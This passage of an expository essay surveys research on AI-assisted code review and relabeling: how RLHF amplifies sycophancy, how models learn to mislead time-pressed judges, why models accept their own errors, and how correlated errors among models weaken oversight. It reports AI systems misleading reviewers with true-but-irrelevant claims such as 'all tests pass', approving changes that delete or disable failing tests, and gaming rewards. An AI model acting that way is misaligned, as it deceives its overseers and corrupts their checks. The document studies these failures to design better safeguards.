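Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that such training, if gentle, makes an unwanted behavior more common when responses that show it already earn more reward on average than those that don't. In the software example, an assistant would learn to call unsafe changes safe if reviewers accepted that verdict more often than the right one. When deletions are visible, reviewers probably wouldn't do this, because most of them recognize the danger, so the reward would make the assistant more accurate.

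Errors on hidden deletions, however, can grow with training. Suppose the assistant calls half of these deletions safe, and reviewers accept 70% of those explanations but only 50% of the ones that warn of danger. If the company trains the assistant to imitate the accepted explanations, it will call 58% of hidden deletions safe after one round and 84% after five. Reviewers will also accept more of its explanations, which the company may mistake for progress.

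*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had participants talk briefly with AI assistants that argued for true or false answers. It found no overall sign that true answers were more persuasive, but assistants that had been helpful earlier were more persuasive than unhelpful ones. Labelers could therefore accept an assistant's wrong explanations of flagged changes because it has a good record on ordinary ones.

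*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to above 80%, while several kinds of misleading language became more common in a test about marketing products. One was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, as the assistant does with "all tests pass."

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead the people who judge them, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then had people with limited time judge the results. Training made people approve more answers but hardly made the answers more accurate. Approval of wrong story answers rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. Approval of wrong programs rose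 from 30% to 48%.

The programming part of Wen and colleagues' study resembles the software example. They had noticed that their reviewers relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote, and they were harder to read. A probe that detected deliberately planted misbehavior almost perfectly did little better than chance on models trained this way.

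Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story part. The training software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable, and the model that assigned the rewards hadn't seen the stories. The trained model had little chance of answering correctly, so it could only learn to sound correct. When they fixed these problems in one of the two versions and switched to a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw it exploit the reward. They didn't repeat the part with human judges. In the programming part, the software had cut off about a third of the prompts, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if such faults explained most of that result.

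In a reply that accompanies the critique, the original researchers defend withholding the stories as realistic, since people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. This is a weak defense of the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, because developers would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. But the flawed setup is fairly close to circular assistance, where the assistant with the failed mapping can't tell which changes are unsafe and the reviewer who decides its reward hasn't opened the test files. Training the assistant to get its explanations accepted can therefore make them more convincing, but it can hardly make them more accurate.

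## What the model that failed can still contribute

If the software company kept the failed model and its siblings away from flagged changes, it would lose a lot of useful help. The model's concept of "safe" has failed, but the model may be as good as ever at reading code, tracing function calls, or predicting an error message. It already has knowledge of the company's records and costs little to use. The developers also have to repair this model, so they need to find out how it reaches its decisions.

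These are good reasons to keep it in the work. Whether its help is circular depends on what people ask it.

### Explaining the input and explaining the model

Suppose a model approves a code change that deletes a test that would have failed. "This change is safe because all tests pass" is an explanation of the input, and the failed mapping makes it wrong. "I approved this change because all tests passed" is an explanation of the model, and because it is accurate, it reveals the failed mapping.

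A reviewer who reads the explanation that way learns that the approval depended on the test results, so it isn't evidence of safety if the change tampered with the tests. Because this applies to every flagged change that edits tests, one such explanation may help the developers more than a hundred corrected labels. They can look for unsafe changes that pass all their tests and add those to the training data.

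Knowing why the model approved a change doesn't tell reviewers whether to approve it, however, because the model would have approved an innocent renaming for the same reason. A hurried reviewer may also take "because all tests passed" as an argument for approval. And an explanation can be accurate but useless, such as "I approved this change because it looked safe", which uses the failed concept and so hides the fault. A useful explanation has to name something people can check for themselves, such as the test report.

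*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind. The researchers asked the open model Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function adds "min" to its result, so "max" isn't always the largest number it can return. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

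Gemma's explanation of the input would mislead a reviewer about what the code does. An explanation of Gemma's error, that it relies on the names instead of the arithmetic, shows the reviewer what to check in this function and in others. But Gemma didn't provide that explanation. An investigating agent, usually running on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, found such causes by editing prompts and counting how often the behavior changed.

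### Evidence that models can explain themselves

A model has *privileged access* if it can explain its own workings better than another model can with the same evidence. If the failed model has this access, no other model could replace it as a source of information about the fault.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found support for this idea in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, and recorded how its answers changed when they removed the hint. They then trained both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated model of similar size, to predict these results. Qwen predicted its own behavior exactly in 83.4% of cases, while Llama predicted Qwen's behavior exactly in 58.1%. Without the training, Qwen was right in only 8.9% of cases, so a company can't expect good answers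 just by asking.

They also trained models to describe what kind of text activates a given direction inside Llama-3.1-8B. On features held back from training, Llama scored 76 out of 100, two of its siblings scored 77, and Qwen scored 70. On complete internal states, which were unlike anything in the training data, Llama and the siblings scored between 47 and 50, and Qwen scored 21. Siblings can be nearly as good at explaining a model as the model itself. The same similarity that makes a sibling a poor judge of flagged inputs may help it explain the model that failed, possibly because the researchers fed Llama's internal activity directly into each explainer, and a model with similar internals can interpret that activity more easily.

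Retraining during the repair cycle also changes the model's behavior, which could leave its explanations out of date. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how their original versions had behaved, with a penalty to discourage changes in the behavior itself. The behavior still drifted a little, so some of the original explanations no longer fitted. The training labels described only the old behavior, yet in those cases the models' explanations matched their current behavior 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments of stories from Reddit, and 63% on decisions to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this effect *introspective coupling*.

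They also found signs that the answer and the explanation share internal machinery. When they copied internal activity from one prompt into another, the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89. In a model trained without the penalty, the correlation was 0.53, and the explanations fitted the old behavior better than the new. Coupling also required labels reasonably close to the model's current behavior. When the labels contained random errors, coupling appeared if at least 70% of them were right, but not at 60%.

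If the effect carries over to code review, developers could retrain the model on relabeled examples and then ask the new version whether a failing test would change its verdict, without preparing new explanations. But each model in these experiments learned a single narrow task, and the question always named the suspected cause, as in "if the hint were removed", so developers would have to suspect the tests before asking about them.

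*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) studied explanations that models give without special training. Eighteen models judged cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their verdicts. Other models then predicted each model's verdict on a similar case with one or two details changed. Seeing the explanation eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. A model's own explanation helped 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same verdict.

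The advantage is real but small, and between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A reviewer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue into the women.

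### Why other studies find no advantage

Karvonen and colleagues tested privileged access on a much wider range of behavior. Their system collected surprising replies to prompts, mostly from real users, and measured which edits to the prompt made the behavior more or less common. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the pair Li and colleagues had used for hints, to predict these results. Each training run used about 24,000 results from one of the two models. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own.

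They also trained models to explain their behavior in their own words. These explanations helped weaker AI readers predict what a model would do. But the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled stronger readers, who did better with the conversation alone.

Models' descriptions of their general tendencies seem even less specific to themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a model's answers about itself predicted its behavior less well (a score of 0.24) than other models' answers about themselves did (0.35). Larger models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, cites a finding that models were no better at predicting the randomness setting of their own outputs than that of other models' outputs.

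The studies may disagree partly because they asked models for different things. Qwen can predict the answer it would give without a hint by working through the question again, while Llama has to guess what Qwen knows. That would give Qwen an advantage even without any insight into its own reasoning. Reworking the question helps much less when the behavior is a long reply to an unusual request. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that models may need more training on such varied behavior before any private information becomes useful.

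The outsiders also had different amounts of evidence. Mayne and colleagues gave the unrelated explainer only a single verdict, while Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of results. A model may have better information about itself than an outsider with little evidence has, but no better than an outsider trained on a lot of it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't require introspection, since a model may have learned facts about itself during training.

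The software company has a long record of the failed model's approvals and could train an outsider in the same way, so it shouldn't assume that the failed model is the best source of explanations. But it can still test the model's self-descriptions as hypotheses. For example, developers can leave the code unchanged, edit the test report to show one failure, and see whether the model still approves. If the verdict changes, it depends on the report.

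This experiment requires the failed model, but nobody has to trust it. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about their own system, that the measured results are valid no matter how capable the investigator that chose the edits is. A sibling model could therefore propose edits without making the results circular, although it might miss the most revealing one. A full investigation in their study cost one or two dollars.

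### When a model checks its own answers

An experiment on a model's behavior shows what the model relies on, but the reviewer still has to decide whether each change is safe. The failed model could help with this if it could reliably check its own verdict. It might notice its mistake on a second look, or if it didn't know its first answer.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with six open vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. Each model answered questions from five datasets of medical images, then judged in a fresh conversation whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

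To test whether the models were lenient with all wrong answers or especially with their own, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. A judge that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of this range and about 90% at the high end.

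Part of this may be a general preference for their own answers. But in a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the six models' preference was on average about 7 points stronger for the wrong ones. Results varied widely between models, and two showed the opposite pattern. Jin and colleagues don't identify the cause, but mention shared blind spots and a familiar style of answer as possibilities. Either would be a problem for the company, because the failed model would be a particularly poor judge of its own mistakes.

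Even when the models worked on the question again without seeing their original wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it, and only about 8% were correct. A model's second answer is hardly independent of its first, because whatever misled the model the first time is still there.

In another experiment, each model checked its answer, received the verdict and explanation as feedback, and answered again, for up to five rounds. Overall accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and accepted by the model, while 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct. No people took part, but a reviewer who asked the model "are you sure?" several times would probably get the same false reassurance.

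### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues also designed a repair, MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout. It rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing its original answer, which produces a rival. Three steps follow, each in a fresh conversation:

1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the picture. It writes a neutral question about the picture that would tell the answers apart. If one answer is "a single mass" and the other is "two masses", it might ask how many separate masses are visible.
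2. **Measure.** The model sees the picture and this question, but neither answer. It writes down what it observes, and nobody changes that record afterward.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which is the original. It chooses the answer that the observation supports. If this is the original, the acceptance stands. Otherwise MirageCheck withdraws it.

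The purpose of the rival answer is to find a detail on which the original answer could be wrong, not to count as a vote.

MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 71.0% to 44.8%. That is 14.6 percentage points lower than the 59.4% for the best competing method, in which the model writes down what it sees in the picture before judging the answer. (Another set of averages in the paper puts the difference at about 19 points.) Results from one of the datasets, PMC-VQA, show how much more the narrow test achieved than a second opinion:

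| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges its own answer | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| It also answers again, and a disagreement withdraws the acceptance | 64.9% | 18.7% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% |

Despite the improvement, MirageCheck rejected about twice as many right answers as plain self-checking did. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for flagged inputs, because a false rejection takes some of a reviewer's time, while a false acceptance can put a wrong label into the training data. MirageCheck also needs about nine model calls per case, but the extra calls alone don't explain the improvement. On a smaller set of cases, a majority vote over nine ordinary self-checks accepted 76.0% of wrong answers, compared with 55.8% for MirageCheck.

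Even with MirageCheck, the models were weak judges. The average of their accuracy on right answers and their accuracy on wrong answers was 61%, and guessing would give 50%. By this measure, they did no better on the hardest dataset than with plain self-checking. In the five-round experiment, MirageCheck kept overall accuracy from falling but didn't raise it above about 41%. It mostly stops a model from confirming its mistakes and does little to help it find the right answer.

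The choice of question mattered most. When Jin and colleagues removed the Contrast step in a test on part of one dataset, false acceptance rose from 53% to 72%. Showing the model the competing answers while it examined the picture raised false acceptance by only 3 points, and revealing which answer was the original made no clear difference.

They also tested whether any accurate information would help. Models judged statements about whether a structure was in the left or right half of a picture, or in the upper or lower half. Without help, they were correct in 48% of attempts. This fell to 44% when the researchers supplied the structure's true position along the irrelevant axis, such as its height for a left-or-right question, and rose to 57% when they supplied its position along the relevant one. "All tests pass" resembles the irrelevant coordinate, because it is accurate but doesn't settle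 the question. The 57% is also rather low for models that had been given the decisive fact, so they evidently need help drawing conclusions as well as making observations.

### Asking which files changed

The medical models may have erred mostly in perception. A model that misjudges a whole picture can still count the masses in it when asked. A failed mapping is different, because the model may observe everything correctly and still not recognize what matters.

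Suppose the software company applies MirageCheck without modification to a change that deletes a failing test. The model approves the change, then starts again from scratch and approves it for the same reason, so there is no real disagreement to build a check from. If the model has to propose a check anyway, it will probably propose checking whether all the software tests pass. They do, so an accurate observation supports the wrong label.

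The question therefore has to come from a source that doesn't depend on the failed mapping, such as the alarm. The alarm flagged the change for editing test files, a fact that the model's concept of safety leaves out, so the reviewer can begin by asking the assistant which files changed. The assistant doesn't need a correct concept of safety to answer, and the reviewer can check its answer against the company's version-control system, which records every edit.

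The list isn't enough to decide the label, because a developer who renames a function also has to edit tests. The next step is to run the old tests on the new code. A test that calls a renamed function will fail because the function doesn't exist, while the deleted check will fail because the code gives a wrong result. The assistant can find the deleted lines, explain what they checked and interpret the error message. These findings are evidence, unlike the assistant's verdict, because a wrong result is much more likely if the change is unsafe.

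The failed mapping can still interfere if the model does more than this:

| Step | What the failed model might do | A safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the test | Ask whether all tests pass | An engineer chooses the question, guided by the reason for the alarm |
| Make the observation | Describe a settings file that disables tests as "routine configuration" | A program counts the tests that ran before and after the change |
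| Draw the conclusion | Call the change safe because the remaining tests pass | The reviewer decides |

The settings file is the hardest case. If the reviewer asks which tests the change deletes, the assistant can truthfully answer "none", even though the new settings prevent twenty tests from running. Counting the tests that ran would reveal the problem that this narrow question misses, but someone has to think of counting them.

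A fixed list of questions will therefore catch only the kinds of failure people have already imagined. If the next version of the model learns to trust any change written by a senior developer, questions about test files won't expose the fault. The engineers will need a new question, and they should be wary of letting that model choose it.

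## Whether a separately trained assistant helps

Since the failed model tends to accept its own errors, the company could use a different model to explain flagged inputs. However, only some differences between models remove the cause of a failed mapping. A different model may also be worse at the job, so the company has to weigh independence against accuracy.

### Degrees of independence

Two judges are independent to the extent that they don't share causes of error. A company can make its assistant more independent of the failed model in steps. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general base model to a task.)

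| Step | Shared cause of error it removes | Shared causes it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Misleading earlier messages | Everything the model has learned, including the failed mapping |
| Different fine-tuning | Faults from the last stage of training | Faults in the base model |
| Different base model | Faults particular to one base model | Patterns in data that both models learned from |
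| Different training data | Patterns found in only one model's data | Mistakes and gaps in the human labels |
| Different human labels | Mistakes and gaps in one set of labels | Mistakes that most people make |

Starting a new conversation takes almost no effort, and it can help if the earlier messages caused the problem, as in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. Otherwise it changes little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for errors in code and documents it had written. On a scale that rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms, it scored 28.6 out of 100 in a new session and 27.1 in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

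The most useful step depends on where the fault came from. In the software example, it came from the old approvals, where "all tests pass" fits every label. A base model from another developer would probably learn the same rule if the company fine-tuned it on those approvals. A model that has the same base as the failed one but wasn't trained on the approvals might not have the fault. For this kind of failure, the data and labels probably matter more than the base model.

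Measurements on image classifiers also suggest that training data matters. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) compared a standard network with dozens of others of similar accuracy and counted the images that only one network in each pair got right. This number was lowest when the networks differed only in their random starting point. It rose with different training settings, then a different architecture, then a different training objective, and was highest with a different dataset. Combining the standard network (76.5% accurate) with a very differently trained one (75.5%) gave 83.4% accuracy.

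Outsiders can't easily tell how many of these steps separate two commercial models. Different developers may have used much of the same data, or even the same base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

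### How often two judges accept the same false claim

Suppose two judges consider a set of false claims, such as "this change is safe" for a series of unsafe changes. *False agreement* occurs when both accept the same false claim, so that neither raises an objection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give its rate as

FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

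Here FA is the share of false claims that both judges accept, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares each accepts. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and positive if the judges tend to accept the same false claims. The term p₁·p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is due to correlation.

If both judges accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, then FA is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 9.8%. The company could replace one of the judges with a less closely related model:

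| Second judge | Its error rate | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Less related, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Less related, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

A different but weaker assistant can therefore do worse than a closely related one. In this example, the benefit of the lower correlation disappears once the new judge's error rate reaches about 26%.

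The error rates also limit how much the correlation can matter, because two judges can't both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone. In the software example, the failed model approves 90% of the unsafe flagged changes, and the separate assistant approves 20%. The share that both approve must therefore be between 10% and 20%, whatever the correlation. When the failed model is nearly always wrong, the assistant's own error rate on the same inputs matters most.

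The assistant's correlation with the reviewer can matter more. In the earlier example, the two wrongly agreed on 60 unsafe changes instead of 24 when the same changes tended to fool both, a correlation of about 0.49. A company that focuses on making the assistant unlike the failed model could overlook this and end up with an assistant that makes the same mistakes as its reviewers.

### Pairing models from different families

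Gorbett and colleagues tested whether models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, share fewer errors than models from the same family. They used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five sets of true and false claims. They read each model's judgments from its internal activity with two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activity for true claims and for false ones, while a logistic probe fits a boundary between the two groups.

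| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Correlation of errors, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing across families lowered the correlation with both probes but barely changed false agreement. Only about half of the false agreement came from correlated errors, so the lower correlation prevents about one false agreement per hundred false claims.

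The comparison is biased against mixed-family pairs. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both mixed and same-family pairs. With mass-mean probes, a gain of about one point remained, but it was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

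False agreement for particular pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. The choice of assistant can therefore matter greatly, but the assistant's family is a poor guide to that choice.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about different model families. They had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic, general knowledge and other subjects, and had models judge whether the solutions were correct. They measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted solutions that were correct minus the share of all the solver's solutions that were correct.

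Checkers from a different family usually gave the largest benefit, and models checking their own solutions gave the smallest. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong solutions it accepted. More reasoning training made models better at checking other families' solutions but worse at checking their own. An unrelated checker may help more than these results suggest, because Lu and colleagues counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as two families, so some of their cross-family pairs were closely related models.

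The two studies may disagree because they gave the judges different things to read. The models in the study by Lu and colleagues read a solution that another model had written, and they may have been more lenient with reasoning like their own. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims, which neither had written. An assistant that sees the failed model's explanation is also reading another model's reasoning, so the choice of model family may matter more. If it sees only the code change, the weaker result from Gorbett and colleagues is probably the better guide.

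The benefit also depends on the type of question. Lu and colleagues found it was larger in mathematics and logic than in factual subjects, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. So a separate assistant may be good at tracing what a code change does, but no better than the failed model at judging whether the company's systems depend on it.

### A check that needs no labels

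The formula requires the judges' error rates, but flagged inputs arrive without the labels needed to calculate them. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without any labels. It uses pairs of complementary claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72."

A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. If two judges both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is called the *consistency floor* because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

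Suppose two judges consider 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they both accept the true claim as well. The consistency floor is then 6%, but the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. If both judges reject the true claim in the other 4 pairs, their answers there are consistent, and someone without the labels can't distinguish them from the answers of two judges who are right.

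How much the check finds depends on the judges. For the models' plain yes-or-no answers, the floor was between 71% and 98% of all false agreement, depending on the dataset. But the models were biased toward "yes", which made them contradict themselves more often. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this bias, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes it was 5% to 77%, partly because the probes were trained on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers.

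The check is likely to miss a failed mapping that both models share. In the software example, the complementary claims could be "this change is safe to merge" and "this change is not safe to merge." For a change that deletes a failing test, the failed model and its sibling would both accept the first claim and reject the second, because all the remaining tests pass. The consistency floor would be zero even if both models were wrong about every unsafe change. A low floor is thus little reason to trust a pair of judges, though a high floor is a good reason to reject them.

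Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors among claims that both probes classified as true with low confidence. Among the least confident 10% of these claims, about 23% were false, compared with 10% of all claims that both probes classified as true. This method could help a company decide which agreed labels to recheck. But it would tend to miss a failed mapping that produces confident answers, such as "all tests pass."

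### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Better models may not make this problem less important. They make fewer mistakes, but several studies have found that the mistakes they still make are more alike.

In one dataset that Kim and colleagues examined, 71 models answered questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

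*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a study of 130 models. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. The stronger models' mistakes overlapped more, on a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

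Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes like their own. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). In a separate experiment, models trained on another model's labels improved more when the two had made different mistakes. A separately trained assistant could therefore be more useful for relabeling than an equally accurate sibling.

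Using a whole panel of assistants may not solve the problem. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry as much information gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, and so did asking all nine to reason before answering.

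Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about such sentences. Some of the shared "errors" could therefore be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about 2 on a test of AI responses, where the right answers are more definite, so disagreement among people probably isn't the main reason for the shared errors.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that groups of models with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong. On one mathematics test, all 17 models failed on 5.2% of the problems. On a science test, every one of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. The software company should therefore count the changes that the failed model, the assistant and an unaided reviewer all get wrong, rather than try to infer that number from pairwise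 correlations.

Different kinds of AI judges can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well language models and decision models, another kind of AI judge, grade work against written criteria. The two kinds of model made correlated errors, and a decision model from a second vendor showed a similar pattern. Possible causes include overly literal reading, similar training, and conventions that the human graders followed but never wrote down. If the cause is an unwritten convention, changing the model won't help, but writing the convention down might.

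### Many results with one hidden weakness

The same problem arises on a larger scale when AI systems do AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps researchers judge whether the next is safe. They argue that the plan could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if none of the AIs is trying to deceive them.

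They give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but share a hidden assumption. Treating the papers as independent would produce far too much confidence, as it would with siblings that always give the same verdict.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden connections to be more common in research done by AIs than in research done by humans, because the AIs may share parameters, training data and training methods. AIs can also produce so many papers that nobody can trace all the connections between them. Human review may not be enough, because reviewers share biases too, and training AIs to satisfy them leaves the errors they are least likely to notice.

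This argument isn't based on measurements, and human researchers also share assumptions. But it applies quite directly to a company that relies on several AI checks. The company might have one model write explanations, another review the relabels and a third test the retrained model, and count these as three safeguards. If all three learned what "safe" means from the same approvals, they could miss the same unsafe changes.

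### A second model as a reviewer

Song's experiment comes closer to the work of a software reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a total of 30 code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Claude and three models from other developers reviewed them without knowing where the errors were, and a program compared their reports with the 150 planted errors.

One review by Claude in a new session and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). This looks like a clear advantage for using a different model.

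But GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Its single review also found 64 errors, as many as Claude's two reviews together. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

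The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shows the trade-off between difference and accuracy. Its findings overlapped less with Claude's than GPT-5.4's did, but it scored only 24.0, while Claude scored 27.1 when reviewing its own work in the original session. Some of the low overlap may be because Gemini found so few errors.

Other details make the size of the advantage uncertain. The 56.7% and 42.7% come from one combination of runs, and in other combinations, mixed pairs found as few as 44.7%. The list of errors was in Korean, but most of Claude's reviews in that run were in English, so the program may have scored Claude too low. Claude also scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7 against 37.2), though Song didn't test whether that difference was significant.

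A separate model can also raise false alarms because it lacks knowledge the original model has. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms to such gaps, and most of these were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A general-purpose assistant might make the same mistake about the company's own tools, and reviewers who see too many mistaken objections could start to ignore the correct ones.

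### Why flagged inputs need their own evidence

These studies measured shared errors using either ordinary test questions or errors that researchers had planted. None used inputs that an alarm had flagged because one model's concept had failed, and the average overlap on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of the overlap on those flagged inputs.

Suppose the failed model approves 200 of 1,000 unsafe changes, and a separate assistant with the same error rate repeats 82 of those errors. The correlation between their errors is then 0.26, as in the earlier calculation. If 60 of the model's 200 errors involve deleted tests, the 82 shared errors could include all 60 of them or none. The correlation would be the same either way, but the assistant would be useless for relabeling those changes in the first case and excellent in the second.

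The closest evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a study of reward models, which learn from human preferences to score the output of other models. The researchers trained five base models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They fine-tuned each base model five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

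Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of many outputs. This method tends to select outputs that the model scores too highly, much as an alarm selects inputs that the failed model misjudges. Other reward models built on the same base model also scored these outputs too highly. Reward models built on a different base gave them significantly lower scores, and the gap remained in larger models. Using a different base model can therefore remove some shared errors on the inputs where one model fails.

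Other errors remained even when the researchers combined five reward models with different bases. Systems trained to score well on the combination still wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was quality, and too short when the goal was factual accuracy. All five reward models had learned from the same human judgments and had evidently picked up some of the same wrong preferences.

These models were small by current standards, but the result fits the earlier reasoning about the ladder of independence. A new base model removes errors that arose by accident in one training run, but is less likely to remove an error that every model learns from the data. "All tests pass" is probably an error that every model learns, because it is the simplest rule that fits the company's approvals. An assistant that wasn't trained on those approvals is more likely to avoid the rule, but could still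 have learned it elsewhere, for example if its developer rewarded it for writing code that passes tests.

### Testing an assistant for the failed mapping

Once the company's developers know or suspect which rule the failed model relies on, they can check a new assistant for the same fault by testing it on changes where that rule gives the wrong answer. Engineers should label these changes without AI help, and all the changes should pass their remaining tests. The collection also needs safe changes, or an assistant could do well by objecting to every edited test.

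| Change | Right label | Label under "all tests pass" | Label under "no edited tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renames a function and updates its tests | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Removes tests for a discontinued feature | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Deletes a test that the new code would fail | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Turns off failing tests through a settings file | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

An assistant that relies on "all tests pass" will get two of these four kinds of change wrong, and one that objects to every edited test will get three wrong. The company should report results for each kind separately, because an assistant may recognize every deleted test but miss the settings files. Reviewers could then use the assistant for the changes it judges well and ask an engineer about the others.

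The test has to resemble the assistant's actual work. Developers should use the same instructions and answer format as the labeling tool, and place some of the changes late in a long session, after many routine approvals. They should also keep the collection out of the assistant's training data, because the assistant could otherwise learn the answers without learning the concept.

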